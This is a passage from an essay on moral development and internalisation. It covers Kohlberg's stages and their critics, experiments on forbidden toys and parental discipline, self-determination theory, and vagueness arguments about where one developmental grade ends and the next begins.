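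*Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden, 2001) tested Kohlberg's order by asking 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students to sort statements typical of the stages by how sophisticated they were. The students put the statements in Kohlberg's order. This confirms that people recognise the ranking, but not that they went through the stages in that order themselves. It is also unclear whether the stages are separate, since even in Kohlberg's study people reasoned at their main stage only about two-thirds of the time.

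The new manual also made the higher stages much harder to reach. Stage 4 had been the most common stage by age sixteen under the old scoring, but under the new scoring it didn't become the most common until the men were in their twenties and thirties. Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a chart based on the 1983 data, shows stages 1 and 2 falling steeply in early adolescence, stage 3 rising and then falling, and stage 4 rising throughout. Stage 5 appeared only in the mid-twenties and never became common. Kohlberg's figures on cheating, which counted some sixth-graders as principled, date from before the change, so those children would probably score lower now.

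Kohlberg later dropped stage 6 from his scoring. In 1971 he had classified Richard's reasoning at age twenty-four as stage 6, because Richard said that human life had inherent value whether or not any particular person valued it. But Kohlberg and other researchers could not find people who consistently reasoned this way, and he decided that his dilemmas couldn't separate stage 6 from stage 5. He then scored every postconventional answer as stage 5 and kept stage 6 as a "theoretical stage", a philosophical proposal about where development ought to end.

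By this standard, the fifteen-year-old who explains why diaries are private would be about ten years early if her explanation counted as stage 5 reasoning. But she has only understood the point of one rule, and to score at stage 5 a person has to reason from what any good society owes its members. Perhaps people come to grasp principles one rule at a time, and Kohlberg's interview detects only those who have gone on to build a general theory.

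### What young children already know

Irregularities in Kohlberg's data led Turiel to conclude that Kohlberg had put two kinds of knowledge on one scale. Moral rules concern harm, welfare and fairness, while conventions are useful arrangements that a group could have made differently, such as students calling their teacher "professor". Turiel and his colleagues tested whether children know the difference by asking them to imagine there was no rule.

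MoralEdK12 reproduces an interview with a four-year-old girl at her preschool. She had seen a boy hit another child too hard. Asked whether that would be all right if there were no rule about it, she said no, because the other child could get hurt and cry. She had also seen some children being noisy, and she said that would be all right without a rule, "because there is no rule".

If four-year-olds commonly think like this, both Piaget and Kohlberg underestimated them, because on their accounts a child of that age can't separate what is wrong from what adults forbid. Kohlberg's own son was a similar case. At four, he refused to eat meat because it was bad to kill animals, and he kept this up for six months while his parents tried to argue him out of it. After hearing a story about seal hunters, he decided that it would be all right to eat the hunters, so his principle was still crude, but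 he had plainly not learned it by obeying his parents.

Kohlberg's defenders can reply that hitting is an easy case. The harm is visible and there is no good reason for the blow, whereas Heinz has to choose between a life and the law. Someone can know that it hurts to be hit and still not know how to make that choice. Turiel can accept this, because he thinks Kohlberg measured people's growing ability to coordinate different kinds of knowledge. People need that ability even in a cinema queue, where lining up is a convention but someone who pushes in also takes an unfair advantage of those who kept to it. Nucci and Turiel, in *Capturing the Complexity of Moral Development and Education*, add a third kind of knowledge, about matters of privacy and personal choice, which develops alongside the other two.

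Turiel's finding implies that a child can be at the lowest grade, enforced habit, for one moral rule and not for another. A four-year-old may follow a rule against reading other people's diaries only out of enforced habit, since nobody cries when it is broken, but already have her own reason not to hit. So children develop by extending the moral reasons they already have to harms that are harder to see, and by learning to weigh those reasons when they conflict.

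The age at which those reasons begin is less clear. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants*, showed babies of six and ten months a figure trying to climb a hill, another that helped it up and a third that pushed it down. Nearly all of the babies then reached for the helper. Many people took this as evidence that moral evaluation starts before language. But when Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, repeated the experiment with 567 babies in 37 laboratories, about 49 per cent of those who saw the helper and the hinderer chose the helper, about what chance would produce. They used films instead of live puppets, which may have made some difference. Even so, the result greatly weakens the case for moral evaluation in the first year. It does not affect Turiel's evidence, because his four-year-olds could explain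 their judgments.

### Justice, care and village life

Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg at Harvard, argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that he had mistaken one kind of moral thinking for the whole of it. His long-running study included only boys, and his highest stages concern rights and impartial justice. She contrasted two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy. Jake said that Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy worried that Heinz might go to prison and leave his sick wife alone, and thought he should talk to the druggist and find another way. Amy seemed about a stage behind Jake on Kohlberg's scale, although she had noticed things that he had missed.

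If the scale were biased against women, women should score lower. Walker (1984), in *Sex Differences in the Development of Moral Reasoning*, reviewed the studies and found few differences. Where men did score higher, they usually had more education or better jobs. Jaffee and Hyde (2000), in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation*, combined studies of the considerations people use in moral reasoning. Women appealed to care slightly more often than men did (by 0.28 of a standard deviation), and men appealed to justice slightly more often than women did (by 0.19), so the two groups overlap almost completely.

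Gilligan was therefore largely wrong about how women and men differ, but she could still be right that thinking about rights is no more mature than thinking about who will look after a sick woman. Kohlberg later accepted that his stages measured reasoning about justice specifically. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related complaint from philosophers, who disliked that psychology seemed to confirm Kant and refute his rivals. Their complaint was reasonable, since the order in which people adopt views can't by itself show that the later ones are better.

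Kohlberg found the same order of stages among middle-class city boys in the United States, Mexico and Taiwan, and among village boys in Turkey and Yucatán, who moved through the stages more slowly. Boys from different cultures could give different reasons at the same stage. Kohlberg told boys in Taiwan a version of the dilemma in which a man could steal food for his starving wife. Many said the man should steal it, because otherwise he would have to pay for her funeral. In a village of the Atayal, an indigenous people of the island for whom funerals mattered less, boys said he should steal it because he needed her to cook. Kohlberg put both answers at stage 2, since both treat the wife as useful to her husband.

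Adults in different places also stop at different stages. Crain reports that most middle-class adults in American cities reach stage 4, while in isolated villages and tribal communities hardly anyone gets beyond stage 3. In *Cross-Cultural Universality of Social-Moral Development*, Snarey (1985) reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries and found good support for the order of the lower stages, but no stage 5 reasoning in traditional village societies. He also found that people sometimes gave reasons, such as community solidarity, that the manual did not properly cover.

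Kohlberg replied that villagers have little occasion to go further. Care and good intentions work well among people who know each other, and only someone who moves to a city, where strangers don't care about him, learns why people need laws. This plausibly explains the scores, but it makes the ranking harder to defend. If stage 4 solves a problem that villagers don't have, a villager at stage 3 isn't missing anything she needs, and her morality may suit her life as well as the lawyer's suits his.

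### Rawls's three moralities

Kohlberg's theory is about how people reason, and someone could reason at stage 5 without caring much about justice. The American philosopher John Rawls tried to explain how people come to care about it. In chapter VIII of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he describes how a child would develop morally in a just society whose members all know that it is just. He divides this development into three moralities and states a psychological law for each attachment that drives it.

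In the morality of authority, a small child follows her parents' instructions without being able to judge them. According to Rawls's first law, a child whose parents love her, and show it by caring for her good, comes to love them in return. She then wants to be like them and feels guilty when she disobeys. This explains why a child might confess to something nobody has noticed, which fear of punishment can't explain. It also gives Curzer a possible answer to how fear of a scolding turns into shame, since on Rawls's view the shame grows from love and doesn't have to grow from fear. Rawls assumes that the parents are loving, that their rules suit the child's understanding, and that they follow the rules themselves.

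The morality of association begins when she joins in with others, at first within the family and later at school, in games and at work. She learns what makes someone a good sister, friend or team-mate, which requires her to see things from several points of view. Under the second law, once she is capable of affection, and if the arrangement is fair and everyone knows it, she comes to trust and like the others as she sees them do their part. If her brother never touches her letters, she will want to leave his diary alone, and will feel that she has let him down if she doesn't. Piaget's marble players learn in much the same way, but Rawls also explains why they keep the rules when they could gain by cheating. He assumes that the others really do their part, and that she can tell.

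By the end of this phase she may understand the principles of justice quite well, yet still follow them mainly for the sake of people she likes. In the morality of principles she cares about the principles themselves, so she will respect the privacy even of a girl she can't stand. According to Rawls's third law, someone with these earlier attachments, living under just institutions that everyone knows to be just, acquires a sense of justice when she recognises that she and the people she cares about benefit from those institutions.

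All three laws rest on the same tendency to answer good treatment with good will. This makes Rawls's account clearer than most about what moves a person from one grade to the next, and easier to test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes Rawls for relying on Rousseau's *Emile* when Kohlberg's research group was nearby. This is a little unfair, since Rawls cites both Piaget and Kohlberg, and he needed only to show that a just society could bring up people who would support it. But he had no experiments confirming these particular laws.

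The third law explains a change of motive. Rawls thinks that a person comes to understand the principles earlier, by taking on increasingly complicated roles, but he says much less about how that happens. It also isn't clear why recognising a benefit should attach her to a principle rather than to whoever provides the benefit. A girl who is grateful to a fair school might defend the school when it treats an outsider unfairly. To side with the outsider, she has to see that what she valued was the fairness, and the law doesn't explain how she comes to see this. The law also doesn't cover people who grow up under unjust institutions, some of whom care about justice especially strongly because they and the people they love have had so little of it.

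## How does a rule imposed from outside become a person's own?

A child may leave her brother's diary shut because she fears a scolding, and a few years later leave it shut even when nobody could find out. Psychologists call this change internalisation. Curzer relied on it without explaining it, and Rawls explained it by the child's love for her parents. Internalisation is easier to study than most of moral development because an experimenter can forbid something, leave the room and see what the child does.

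### Forbidden toys

In *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, Aronson and Carlsmith (1963) tested 22 children of about four at the Harvard Preschool. An experimenter whom the children knew well had each child rank five toys by choosing between them in pairs. He then put the child's second favourite on a table, said that he didn't want the child to play with it, and left for ten minutes. In the mild version he added that he would be annoyed if the child did. In the severe version he said that he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was just a baby. Each child went through both versions, about 45 days apart.

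No child played with the forbidden toy under either threat, so the two threats worked equally well. But when the experimenter asked the children to rank the toys again, their liking for the forbidden toy had changed in different ways depending on the threat.

| What the experimenter did | Toy rose in the ranking | No change | Toy fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat (22 children) | 4 | 10 | 8 |
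| Severe threat (the same 22) | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| No threat, but he took the toy with him (11 of them) | 7 | 4 | 0 |

Aronson and Carlsmith explain the difference by cognitive dissonance. In the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory, people find it unpleasant to hold two beliefs that clash, and change one of them to relieve the discomfort. A child who wants the tank but isn't playing with it is in this position. If the experimenter has threatened to leave for ever, she knows why she is holding back. If he has only said that he would be annoyed, that hardly seems reason enough, so she decides that the tank isn't much fun. Psychologists call this insufficient justification.

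Aronson and Carlsmith added the condition in the third row of the table because so many children liked the toy more after the severe threat. They suspected that the experimenter had made the toy more attractive by singling it out, or that the children had grown bored with the other four. So in a later session, instead of making a threat, he took the toy with him when he left the room, and it rose in the ranking just as often. The comparison is imperfect because removing the toy also kept the children from having it, and people often want things more when they can't have them. But the mild threat also put the toy out of reach, and eight children still liked it less afterwards.

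It is less clear whether the effect lasts. After 45 days, five of the eleven children who had started with the mild threat ranked the toy lower than they had at first, compared with two of the eleven who had started with the severe threat. With so few children, that difference could be chance.

In *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965), Jonathan Freedman studied what children do later as well as what they like. According to the social psychologist Robert Cialdini, Freedman told boys of seven to nine that it was wrong to play with an expensive battery-controlled robot, then left each of them alone with it and four duller toys. He also told some of the boys that he would be very angry if they disobeyed and would have to do something about it. In each group, 21 of the 22 boys left the robot alone. About six weeks later, a young woman who never mentioned Freedman brought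 the boys back to the same room for a drawing test. While she marked it, she let them play with any toy. Of the boys who played with something, 77 per cent of those who had heard this severe threat chose the robot, compared with 33 per cent of the others.

Nearly every boy in both groups had obeyed, so there were hardly any especially eager boys whom only the severe threat could have held back. The result is therefore unlikely to come from such boys making up for it when they got the chance.

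The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains the same results without assuming that the child feels any discomfort. A boy notices that he left the robot alone when little was stopping him and concludes, as an onlooker might, that he doesn't really want it. A textbook account, *changing attitudes by changing behavior*, presents the preschool experiment this way. The two theories differ on what happens in the child's mind, but both support Cialdini's advice to parents, which is to find a reason just strong enough to make the child obey. For one girl it may be enough to say that lying is bad, while another may also need to hear that her parents would be disappointed.

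Perhaps the boys simply remembered what Freedman had told them. Those who heard the severe threat had learned that he would be angry. Six weeks later he was gone and another adult was offering them any toy in the room, so they could reasonably think the ban had ended. The other boys had heard only that playing with the robot was wrong, which was no less true after Freedman left. This explanation fits Freedman's experiment well but not the preschool one, where even the mild threat mentioned only the experimenter's annoyance, and some children still came to like the toy less.

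Losing interest in a toy is also different from accepting a rule. Cialdini says in one place that the boys had to convince themselves that playing with the robot was wrong, and in another that they came to believe they didn't want to play with it. A boy who finds the robot dull doesn't need a rule, because he has nothing to resist. Aronson and Carlsmith hoped that mild threats might lead children to think less of aggression, just as they came to think less of the toy. But a girl who leaves her brother's diary alone because she has decided it must be boring will pick it up as soon as she hears that she is in it. One could distinguish disliking the robot from accepting a rule against playing with it by asking a boy whether somebody else may play with it.

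The experiments are about sixty years old and small. In Freedman's, the gap between 77 and 33 per cent comes to about ten boys at most. Neither experiment appears to have been replicated on the scale of Lucca and colleagues' study of babies. They make it plausible, but not certain, that heavy threats hinder internalisation.

### Explaining, threatening and withdrawing love

The American psychologist Martin Hoffman studied how parents respond when a child misbehaves. Suppose a mother catches her daughter with her brother's diary. She can send the girl to her room, which Hoffman calls power assertion, or turn away and refuse to speak to her, which he calls love withdrawal. She can also use induction, which means pointing out how an action affects someone else. In this case, she would tell the girl that her brother no longer feels able to write anything down.

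Most scoldings mix these kinds of discipline. Hoffman thought that a parent needs some pressure to get a child's attention, but that too much makes the child think about what will happen to her. Induction turns her attention to her brother. If she can feel some of his distress, and sees that she caused it, she will feel guilty. Later she tends to remember what her mother said but forget that her mother said it, so the thought seems to be her own.

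Hoffman's account answers Curzer's difficulty better than most. Hoffman doesn't have to explain how fear of a scolding turns into guilt, because he thinks the guilt comes from sympathy, which the child already had. His account also makes sense of Freedman's boys, since thinking about an angry man distracts a boy from why he should leave the robot alone.

Hoffman's evidence only partly supported his theory. In 1967 he and Herbert Saltzstein compared seventh-graders' moral development with the discipline their parents used. Children whose mothers often used induction, which relies on explaining, showed more signs of conscience, such as guilt, while those whose mothers relied on power showed fewer. Love withdrawal made little difference. But the pattern appeared mainly in middle-class families. Perhaps induction works only when a child is used to it, or perhaps something else about those families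 accounts for both the induction and the guilt.

Children seem readier to obey when someone else could be hurt. *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* reports that infants obeyed immediately 59 per cent of the time when they were harming someone, 42 per cent when they were endangering themselves and 46 per cent when the issue was practical convenience. The difference remained when the mothers didn't physically intervene. The infants may have cared about the person they were hurting, but they may also have noticed that their mothers were more insistent.

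With a diary, the harm is hard to see, so a parent has to describe it. A description can fail, as Kohlberg's did when he used something close to induction to explain to his son why people don't steal.

In 1994 the psychologists Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow proposed a way to think about such failures. They doubted that any method of discipline works equally well for every child and every misdeed. In their account, a child internalises a parent's value by perceiving the message accurately and accepting it. She is more likely to perceive it accurately if her parents are clear and consistent and use terms she can follow. She is more likely to accept it if she thinks the rebuke fits what she did, if she wants to please the parent, and if she feels that she reached the conclusion herself.

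Kohlberg's son seems to have perceived the message and rejected it. A child can also accept a message she has misunderstood, which is harder to notice. If a mother says "leave your brother's things alone", her daughter may think her mother objects to the mess she makes. She may accept this completely, and so put her brother's diary back where she found it after reading it. She has internalised a rule, though it isn't the one her mother meant. Better explanations would reduce such mistakes, but Grusec and Goodnow's account also shows why a parent can't judge success by the child's sincerity.

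### Willing obedience and the temperament objection

A child who obeys at once may do so eagerly or only because her mother is standing over her. The developmental psychologist Grazyna Kochanska called these committed and situational compliance. In her laboratory, mothers asked their toddlers to put toys away and told them not to touch some attractive toys on a shelf. Compliance was committed if the child took up the task as if it were her own and carried on without reminders, and situational if she cooperated only while her mother kept prompting her.

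Toddlers more often showed committed compliance when leaving the shelf alone than when tidying up, so a child can follow one rule willingly and another grudgingly. Kochanska followed children over several years and found that those who showed more committed compliance also tended to keep rules better when alone. Situational compliance had no such link to later conduct. She took committed compliance to be an early form of internalisation that grows out of a warm, responsive relationship between parent and child. This agrees with Rawls's first law, in which a child who feels loved wants to be like her parents.

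*Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* makes a similar distinction between willing and coerced compliance, but concedes that the intention behind a child's obedience can be hard to judge. A cheerful toddler may be clearing up the toys just because she likes putting things in boxes.

Researchers have also asked mothers to rate their children, using a questionnaire that Kochanska and her colleagues developed. *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules* gives examples of its items, which mothers rate from 1 to 7. One is that the child rarely repeats forbidden behaviour "even if adult is not present", which a mother can't easily know. Others cover whether the child owns up without prompting and is eager to make amends. Mothers' answers to related questions agreed well with one another, but that could happen even if each mother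 was answering from a general impression that her child was good.

One item measures whether the child gets upset when a guest breaks a household rule. A child who cries because a visitor has kept his shoes on treats the rule as binding. Piaget would have called this moral realism, and Turiel would have said she had mistaken a convention for a moral rule. So a high score can be good evidence that a child has internalised her family's rules, and also a sign that she doesn't yet understand their purpose.

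Hoffman's and Kochanska's findings both face a more general objection. Parents may explain things to an easy-going child because explaining works with him, and threaten a wild one because nothing else does. The child's temperament would then produce both the gentle discipline and the good behaviour, and the discipline might contribute nothing. Some children are also better at stopping themselves (they have more inhibitory control), so they would leave a tempting toy alone more often than other children who accepted the rule just as fully.

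Following children over time doesn't answer this objection, because a placid toddler may grow into a placid schoolchild. Kochanska gave a better reply in 1997, when she reported that gentle discipline went with a stronger conscience in fearful children but made little difference to fearless ones, for whom a close and cooperative relationship with the mother mattered more. If temperament alone explained conscience, it would be odd for different kinds of parenting to go with good results in different kinds of children. A fearful child may feel anxious enough after a quiet word to take in what her mother says, while a fearless one may barely notice it and need some other reason to care.

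The forbidden-toy experiments offer another reply, because the experimenter decided which threat a child heard. In Aronson and Carlsmith's experiment the same children heard both threats, so differences in temperament can't explain why the toy fell in their ranking only after the mild one. But we can learn only a little about years of family life from a ten-minute ban on a toy, and the studies of family life can't fully separate the parents' influence from the child's. Both kinds of evidence indicate that heavy pressure is a poor way to get children to adopt a rule, but neither shows nearly as clearly that explaining the rule is what makes them adopt it.

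### Four ways of following a rule

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, the American psychologists behind self-determination theory, think a person can internalise a rule to different degrees, rather than only fully or not at all. *Processes of increasing medical residents' intrinsic motivation* briefly defines the four kinds of regulation they distinguish, which apply to the girl and her brother's diary as follows.

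- **External regulation:** she leaves it shut because her parents would punish her for opening it, or reward her for leaving it.
- **Introjected regulation:** she has taken in the rule without fully accepting it, and keeps it to avoid guilt or to stay proud of herself.
- **Identified regulation:** she consciously values what the rule is for, and accepts it as important to her.
- **Integrated regulation:** she has also weighed the rule against her other values, such as openness between friends and her wish to keep her brother safe, and brought them into agreement.

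External regulation is the same as enforced habit. The other three are all kinds of internalised rule, since a girl could follow any of them when home alone. *The antecedents and consequences of autonomous and controlled motivation* describes a further distinction within introjection, between acting to feel proud and acting to avoid guilt.

*Adultcentrism in the moral instruction of Di Zi Gui* applies the theory to a Chinese text that teaches children how to behave, and describes introjection as surveillance that has "moved inward". One precept warns that a child who harms her moral conduct brings shame to her parents. The warning could teach her to consider how her conduct affects people close to her, as induction does. It could also make her feel that her parents' affection depends on her conduct, as love withdrawal does. Hoffman's categories are therefore not fully separate, because a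 parent can say "think how your mother feels" as an explanation or as a threat.

Deci and Ryan call regulation autonomous when a person endorses what she does. This standard is weaker than the traditional one for autonomy. At sixteen, Kohlberg's subject Richard probably endorsed his rule against mercy killing completely, and he may even have integrated it with the rest of his beliefs. He could therefore count as autonomous in self-determination theory, even though he based the rule on God's authority.

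*Fear and the internalization of external regulation* sums up evidence that introjection may need only that people feel competent and connected to others, while the fuller forms of internalisation, identified and integrated regulation, may also need them to feel that they are acting by choice. A girl who loves her parents and knows how to please them could then come to enforce their rule on herself, but she would need some freedom to question it before she came to value it. This would give Peters a reason to worry about parents who punish a boy for asking why.

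### Whether the four form one continuum

Supporters of self-determination theory usually arrange these kinds of regulation along a line. *Qualitative motivation with sets and relations* presents a version that runs from external causes of action to internal ones and ends in intrinsic motivation, doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable. This version leaves out integrated regulation, so the number of kinds on the line varies between versions.

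If the kinds do lie on one line, researchers can sum up a person's motivation in a single number. One common formula, the relative autonomy index, doubles the intrinsic score, adds the identified score, subtracts the introjected score and subtracts twice the external score. Suppose a girl rates her reasons for leaving her brother's diary shut from 1 to 7. She gives 1 to enjoyment, 6 to his privacy, 2 to guilt and 3 to fear of punishment, so her index is 2 + 6 − 2 − 6, or zero. Another girl who gives 1 to every reason also scores zero (2 + 1 − 1 − 2), even though she has hardly any reason to leave the diary alone and the first girl cares a good deal about her brother's privacy.

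In 2014 Emanuela Chemolli and Marylène Gagné argued against the index and the continuum on which it rests. They analysed two questionnaires, about motivation at work and in education, and found only weak evidence that the answers lay along a single dimension. They recommended that researchers keep a separate score for each kind of regulation. *Adjusting Potentially Confounded Scoring Protocols for Motivation Aggregation in Organismic Integration Theory* (2016) also discusses problems with combining the scores.

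Three years later Gagné reached a more favourable view of the continuum, in a meta-analysis with Joshua Howard and Julien Bureau. If the kinds of regulation are in order, neighbouring kinds should correlate more strongly than distant ones. Identified regulation, for example, should correlate more strongly with intrinsic motivation than with external regulation. The studies they combined largely showed this pattern, although the distances between the kinds varied between samples.

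These results are easier to reconcile than they look, because the kinds of regulation may have a definite order and still differ in other ways. Some later researchers use models that allow for both the order and the differences. *Examining the psychometric properties of the Chinese Behavioral Regulation in Exercise Questionnaire-3*, for example, uses a bifactor model, in which each answer reflects both a general factor and something specific to one kind of regulation.

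Even if the kinds of motivation fell into a perfect order, that would not show that children move through them in that order. *Advances on Self-Regulation Models* describes motivation in this theory as progressively internalised, but the evidence for the order comes mostly from comparing people's answers at one time. Ryan and Deci don't claim that everyone has to pass through each kind in turn. A girl could value her brother's privacy from the start, because she keeps a diary too, and never go through a phase of guilt. Much of the research also concerns jobs, schoolwork and exercise, where it makes sense to hope that people will end up enjoying what they do. Few people will ever enjoy leaving a diary unread, but that doesn't make the rule any less their own.

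### Accepting a rule without understanding it

A person who values what a rule is for must have some idea of its purpose, but her idea can be wrong. The girl may sincerely value the rule about diaries because it keeps the peace at home. She would then see nothing wrong with reading her brother's diary if she were sure he would never find out.

According to Cialdini, someone who has committed himself to a choice looks for further reasons to support it, and the choice may survive the loss of the original reason. Car dealers exploit this by offering a customer a very low price, letting him fill in the forms and perhaps drive the car for a day, and then claiming to find an error that raises the price. By then he has found other things to like about the car and often buys it anyway. A child who has followed a rule for years can collect reasons for it in the same way. She will have plenty to say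 if asked why it is right, but because she looked for her reasons to support a rule she already meant to keep, they may have little to do with what makes it right.

*The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* describes how an internalised norm becomes a goal in itself, so that a person can follow it without weighing the pros and cons each time and can more easily resist temptation. Internalisation also makes him less flexible, and such norms are very hard to change later. These effects are useful when the rule stops him from reading other people's diaries for fun, but harmful when a life may depend on his opening a private note.

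Integrated regulation does not always prevent this, even though it requires a person to compare the rule with his other values. A man who grows up in a feuding family may believe that he must avenge his brother, and find that this agrees with his loyalty, courage and respect for his father. No one has to threaten him, and he would be ashamed to do anything else. He has made the rule as fully his own as anyone could, but he still hasn't noticed what Piaget's ten-year-old had, that there is no end to revenge.

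## Is there a sharp boundary between one grade and the next?

A girl follows a rule about diaries at ten and understands the principle behind it at fifteen. Asking on which day she changed could mean asking whether the word "principled" has a sharp boundary, or whether her judgement changed suddenly or gradually.

The boundary between two grades could be vague even if children cross it suddenly, and sharp even if they cross it gradually. "Bald" has no sharp boundary, but a man who shaves his head can go from clearly not bald to clearly bald in ten minutes. "Taller than 1.5 metres" has a sharp boundary, but children grow past it too slowly for anyone to see.

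### One day at a time

About 1,826 days separate the girl's tenth birthday from her fifteenth. On her tenth birthday she merely follows a rule. One more day hardly seems enough to take someone from merely following a rule to grasping a principle, so if she merely follows the rule on one day, she still does on the next. Repeating this step 1,826 times leads to the conclusion that she merely follows the rule at fifteen, which is false. Even if she had a sudden insight one afternoon, one could make the same argument using seconds in place of days.

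Philosophers call this kind of argument a sorites, from the Greek for "heap", because one more grain never seems to turn a few grains into a heap. The first premise is true and the conclusion is false, so the error must be in the repeated step or in the logic that joins the steps.

Epistemicists, such as the British philosopher Timothy Williamson, reject the repeated step. They think there was a last day on which the girl merely followed the rule, and that nobody can find out which. Suppose it was day 900. Anyone who correctly judged on day 900 that she was still merely following the rule would have judged the same on day 901, when she seemed no different, and would have been wrong. A judgement that is right by so narrow a margin isn't knowledge. This explains our ignorance well, but it is hard to believe that people's loose use of "principled" picks out one day from 1,826.

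Supervaluationists, who follow Kit Fine, point out that one could make "principled" precise in many ways that respect the clear cases. One might require the girl to state the reason for the rule, to apply it to something new, such as a phone, or to keep to it when she loses something by doing so. Each version gives a different last day. Supervaluationists call a statement true if it is true on every acceptable version. So it is true that there was a last day, but not true of any particular day that it was the last. This odd-sounding result fits many real disagreements. For example, two aunts who argue about whether a thirteen-year-old is principled may agree about everything she says and does.

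Degree theorists think that a statement can be partly true. Suppose the truth value of "she merely follows a rule" is 1, or completely true, on her tenth birthday and falls by 1/1,826 each day. On a common version of the theory, each step of the argument is then about 0.9995 true, which is why each step is so persuasive, but the small losses add up until the statement is completely false. This answer is weak because it uses a single number, although the girl's motive, grasp and reach can change at different rates and nothing determines how much each should count.

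On all three views, the girl at fifteen clearly differs from the girl at ten. None of them rules out measurement, since a doctor can measure a child's height without knowing where "tall" begins. People can also draw a line when they need one. English law holds children criminally responsible from the age of ten and German law from fourteen, but this difference doesn't imply that German children develop a conscience four years later.

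### Kant's revolution

Kant thought that a person could not become morally good gradually. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he grants that people can reform their conduct little by little. A drinker becomes moderate for his health, and a liar starts telling the truth for his reputation. Both grow steadier with practice. But neither has become morally good, because each does the right thing for a reason that has nothing to do with its being right. To become good, Kant says, a person needs a "revolution" in his disposition, the basic commitment behind all his particular policies.

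Kant's reason is that everyone, good or wicked, cares about both duty and their own happiness. Whether a person is good or bad therefore depends on which of the two he puts first. A good person pursues happiness as long as duty permits it, while a bad person does his duty as long as it doesn't interfere too much with his happiness. There is no halfway position between putting duty first and putting happiness first, so nobody can reverse the order gradually.

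One could object that people seem to reverse this priority gradually. A shopkeeper might at first be honest only when it costs him no more than five pounds, some years later fifty, and finally five hundred. Kant would answer that the shopkeeper still puts his own happiness first and has only raised his price. He quotes a member of the English Parliament who said that every man has his price. On this view, the revolution comes only when no price would make the shopkeeper dishonest.

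This gives Kant a sharp boundary, but it is inconvenient for describing how people develop. It puts a man who would lie only to save his fortune on the same side as a swindler, and most of the moral improvement that parents and teachers hope to achieve happens on that side.

No one can observe the change either. Other people see only conduct, which may improve gradually whether or not a revolution lies behind it, and Kant thought that people can't fully know even their own motives. He placed the revolution in a person's way of thinking and the gradual reform in their habits and inclinations, so that only God could recognise a lifetime of slow improvement as the result of a single decision. In his *Anthropology* (1798), he more boldly compared the founding of a character to an explosion and suggested that few people attempt it before thirty, but by his own account he had no way of checking.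 The girl could say the same things about diaries at fifteen whether her revolution happened at twelve or not at all. Studies of moral judgement therefore can't confirm or refute Kant, but they can show whether people's reasoning changes in jumps.

### Shifting mixtures

Kohlberg pictured the stages as a staircase, but the people in his long study often gave reasons from a neighbouring stage as well as their main one. The long gaps between his interviews could also make a gradual change look sudden. If a boy moves evenly from stage 3 to stage 4, a researcher who interviews him at thirteen and at seventeen and notes only his main stage will record a sudden change. Averaging can make sudden changes look gradual, because if ten girls each move up suddenly but at different ages, their average will rise smoothly.

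In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) gave up the idea that people move from one distinct stage to the next. They agree with the psychologist Robert Siegler that children usually have several ways of thinking about the same thing, and that development mostly changes how often they use each. Siegler compares this to overlapping waves. At twelve, the girl might sometimes think only that one doesn't read diaries, and at other times think about what her brother wants to keep to himself. Over the years she would gradually have the second thought more often, with no single day on which her thinking changed.

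Rest and his colleagues describe these ways of thinking as schemas, meaning general ideas that people form from repeated experience and use to make sense of new situations. They distinguish three:

- **Personal interests:** what matters is what the people involved, including those one loves, stand to gain or lose. This schema combines Kohlberg's stages 2 and 3.
- **Maintaining norms:** strangers can live together only if the same rules bind everyone, and that is reason enough to keep them. It derives from stage 4.
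- **Postconventional:** people can change their rules, and should judge them by ideals that they could defend to everyone affected. It covers stages 5 and 6.

The shift from the second schema to the third comes closest to the move from an internalised rule to principled judgement. But like Kohlberg's stage 5, these schemas are about how a whole society should cooperate, not about the point of a single rule.

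### The Defining Issues Test

People who take the Defining Issues Test read six dilemmas, including the one about Heinz and the drug. For each, they choose what the person should do, or say that they can't decide. They then rate the importance of a list of considerations, 72 across the six dilemmas, and rank the top four for each. One consideration about Heinz is whether the community's laws are going to be upheld.

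The considerations are fragments of arguments, phrased as questions. According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*, they contain just enough to bring a schema to mind, and people have to supply the rest from what they already think. Someone who has never thought that a law might itself be unfair will see little in a fragment that hints at this idea and will rate it low.

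Kohlberg teased researchers who used the test by comparing it to alchemy, since it seemed to produce valuable results from poor materials. Rest and colleagues reply that his interviews are too demanding, because people often can't explain how they reached a judgement. Recognising an idea is easier than putting it into words, just as it is easier to recognise an old telephone number in a list of five than to recall it. This is partly why postconventional thinking shows up much more often on the test than in the interview.

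The girl may recognise at thirteen that her brother's choice is the important consideration, but not be able to explain why until she is fifteen. Even if she gained each ability overnight, for those two years her side of the boundary would depend on which ability someone tested.

Rest and colleagues also measure how mixed a person's thinking is by comparing how much her ratings differ between schemas with how much they differ within each one. Someone who rates every personal-interest item 1, every norm item 3 and every postconventional item 5 has hardly mixed the schemas. People with a mixture score above 15.705 are classed as "consolidated" and everyone else as "transitional". The researchers chose this cutoff for their own purposes, much as parliaments choose an age of criminal responsibility.

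People can be sorted into six types by which schema they rate highest and how much they mix schemas. In more than 40,000 questionnaires, even the consolidated types gave some weight to all three schemas. When the types were ordered from consolidated personal interests to consolidated postconventional thinking, they correlated with education at about 0.5 and with age at about 0.4. Rest and his colleagues report that people with mixed schemas find the dilemmas harder. They judge difficulty partly by how often people can't decide what to do and how much their scores vary from story to story.

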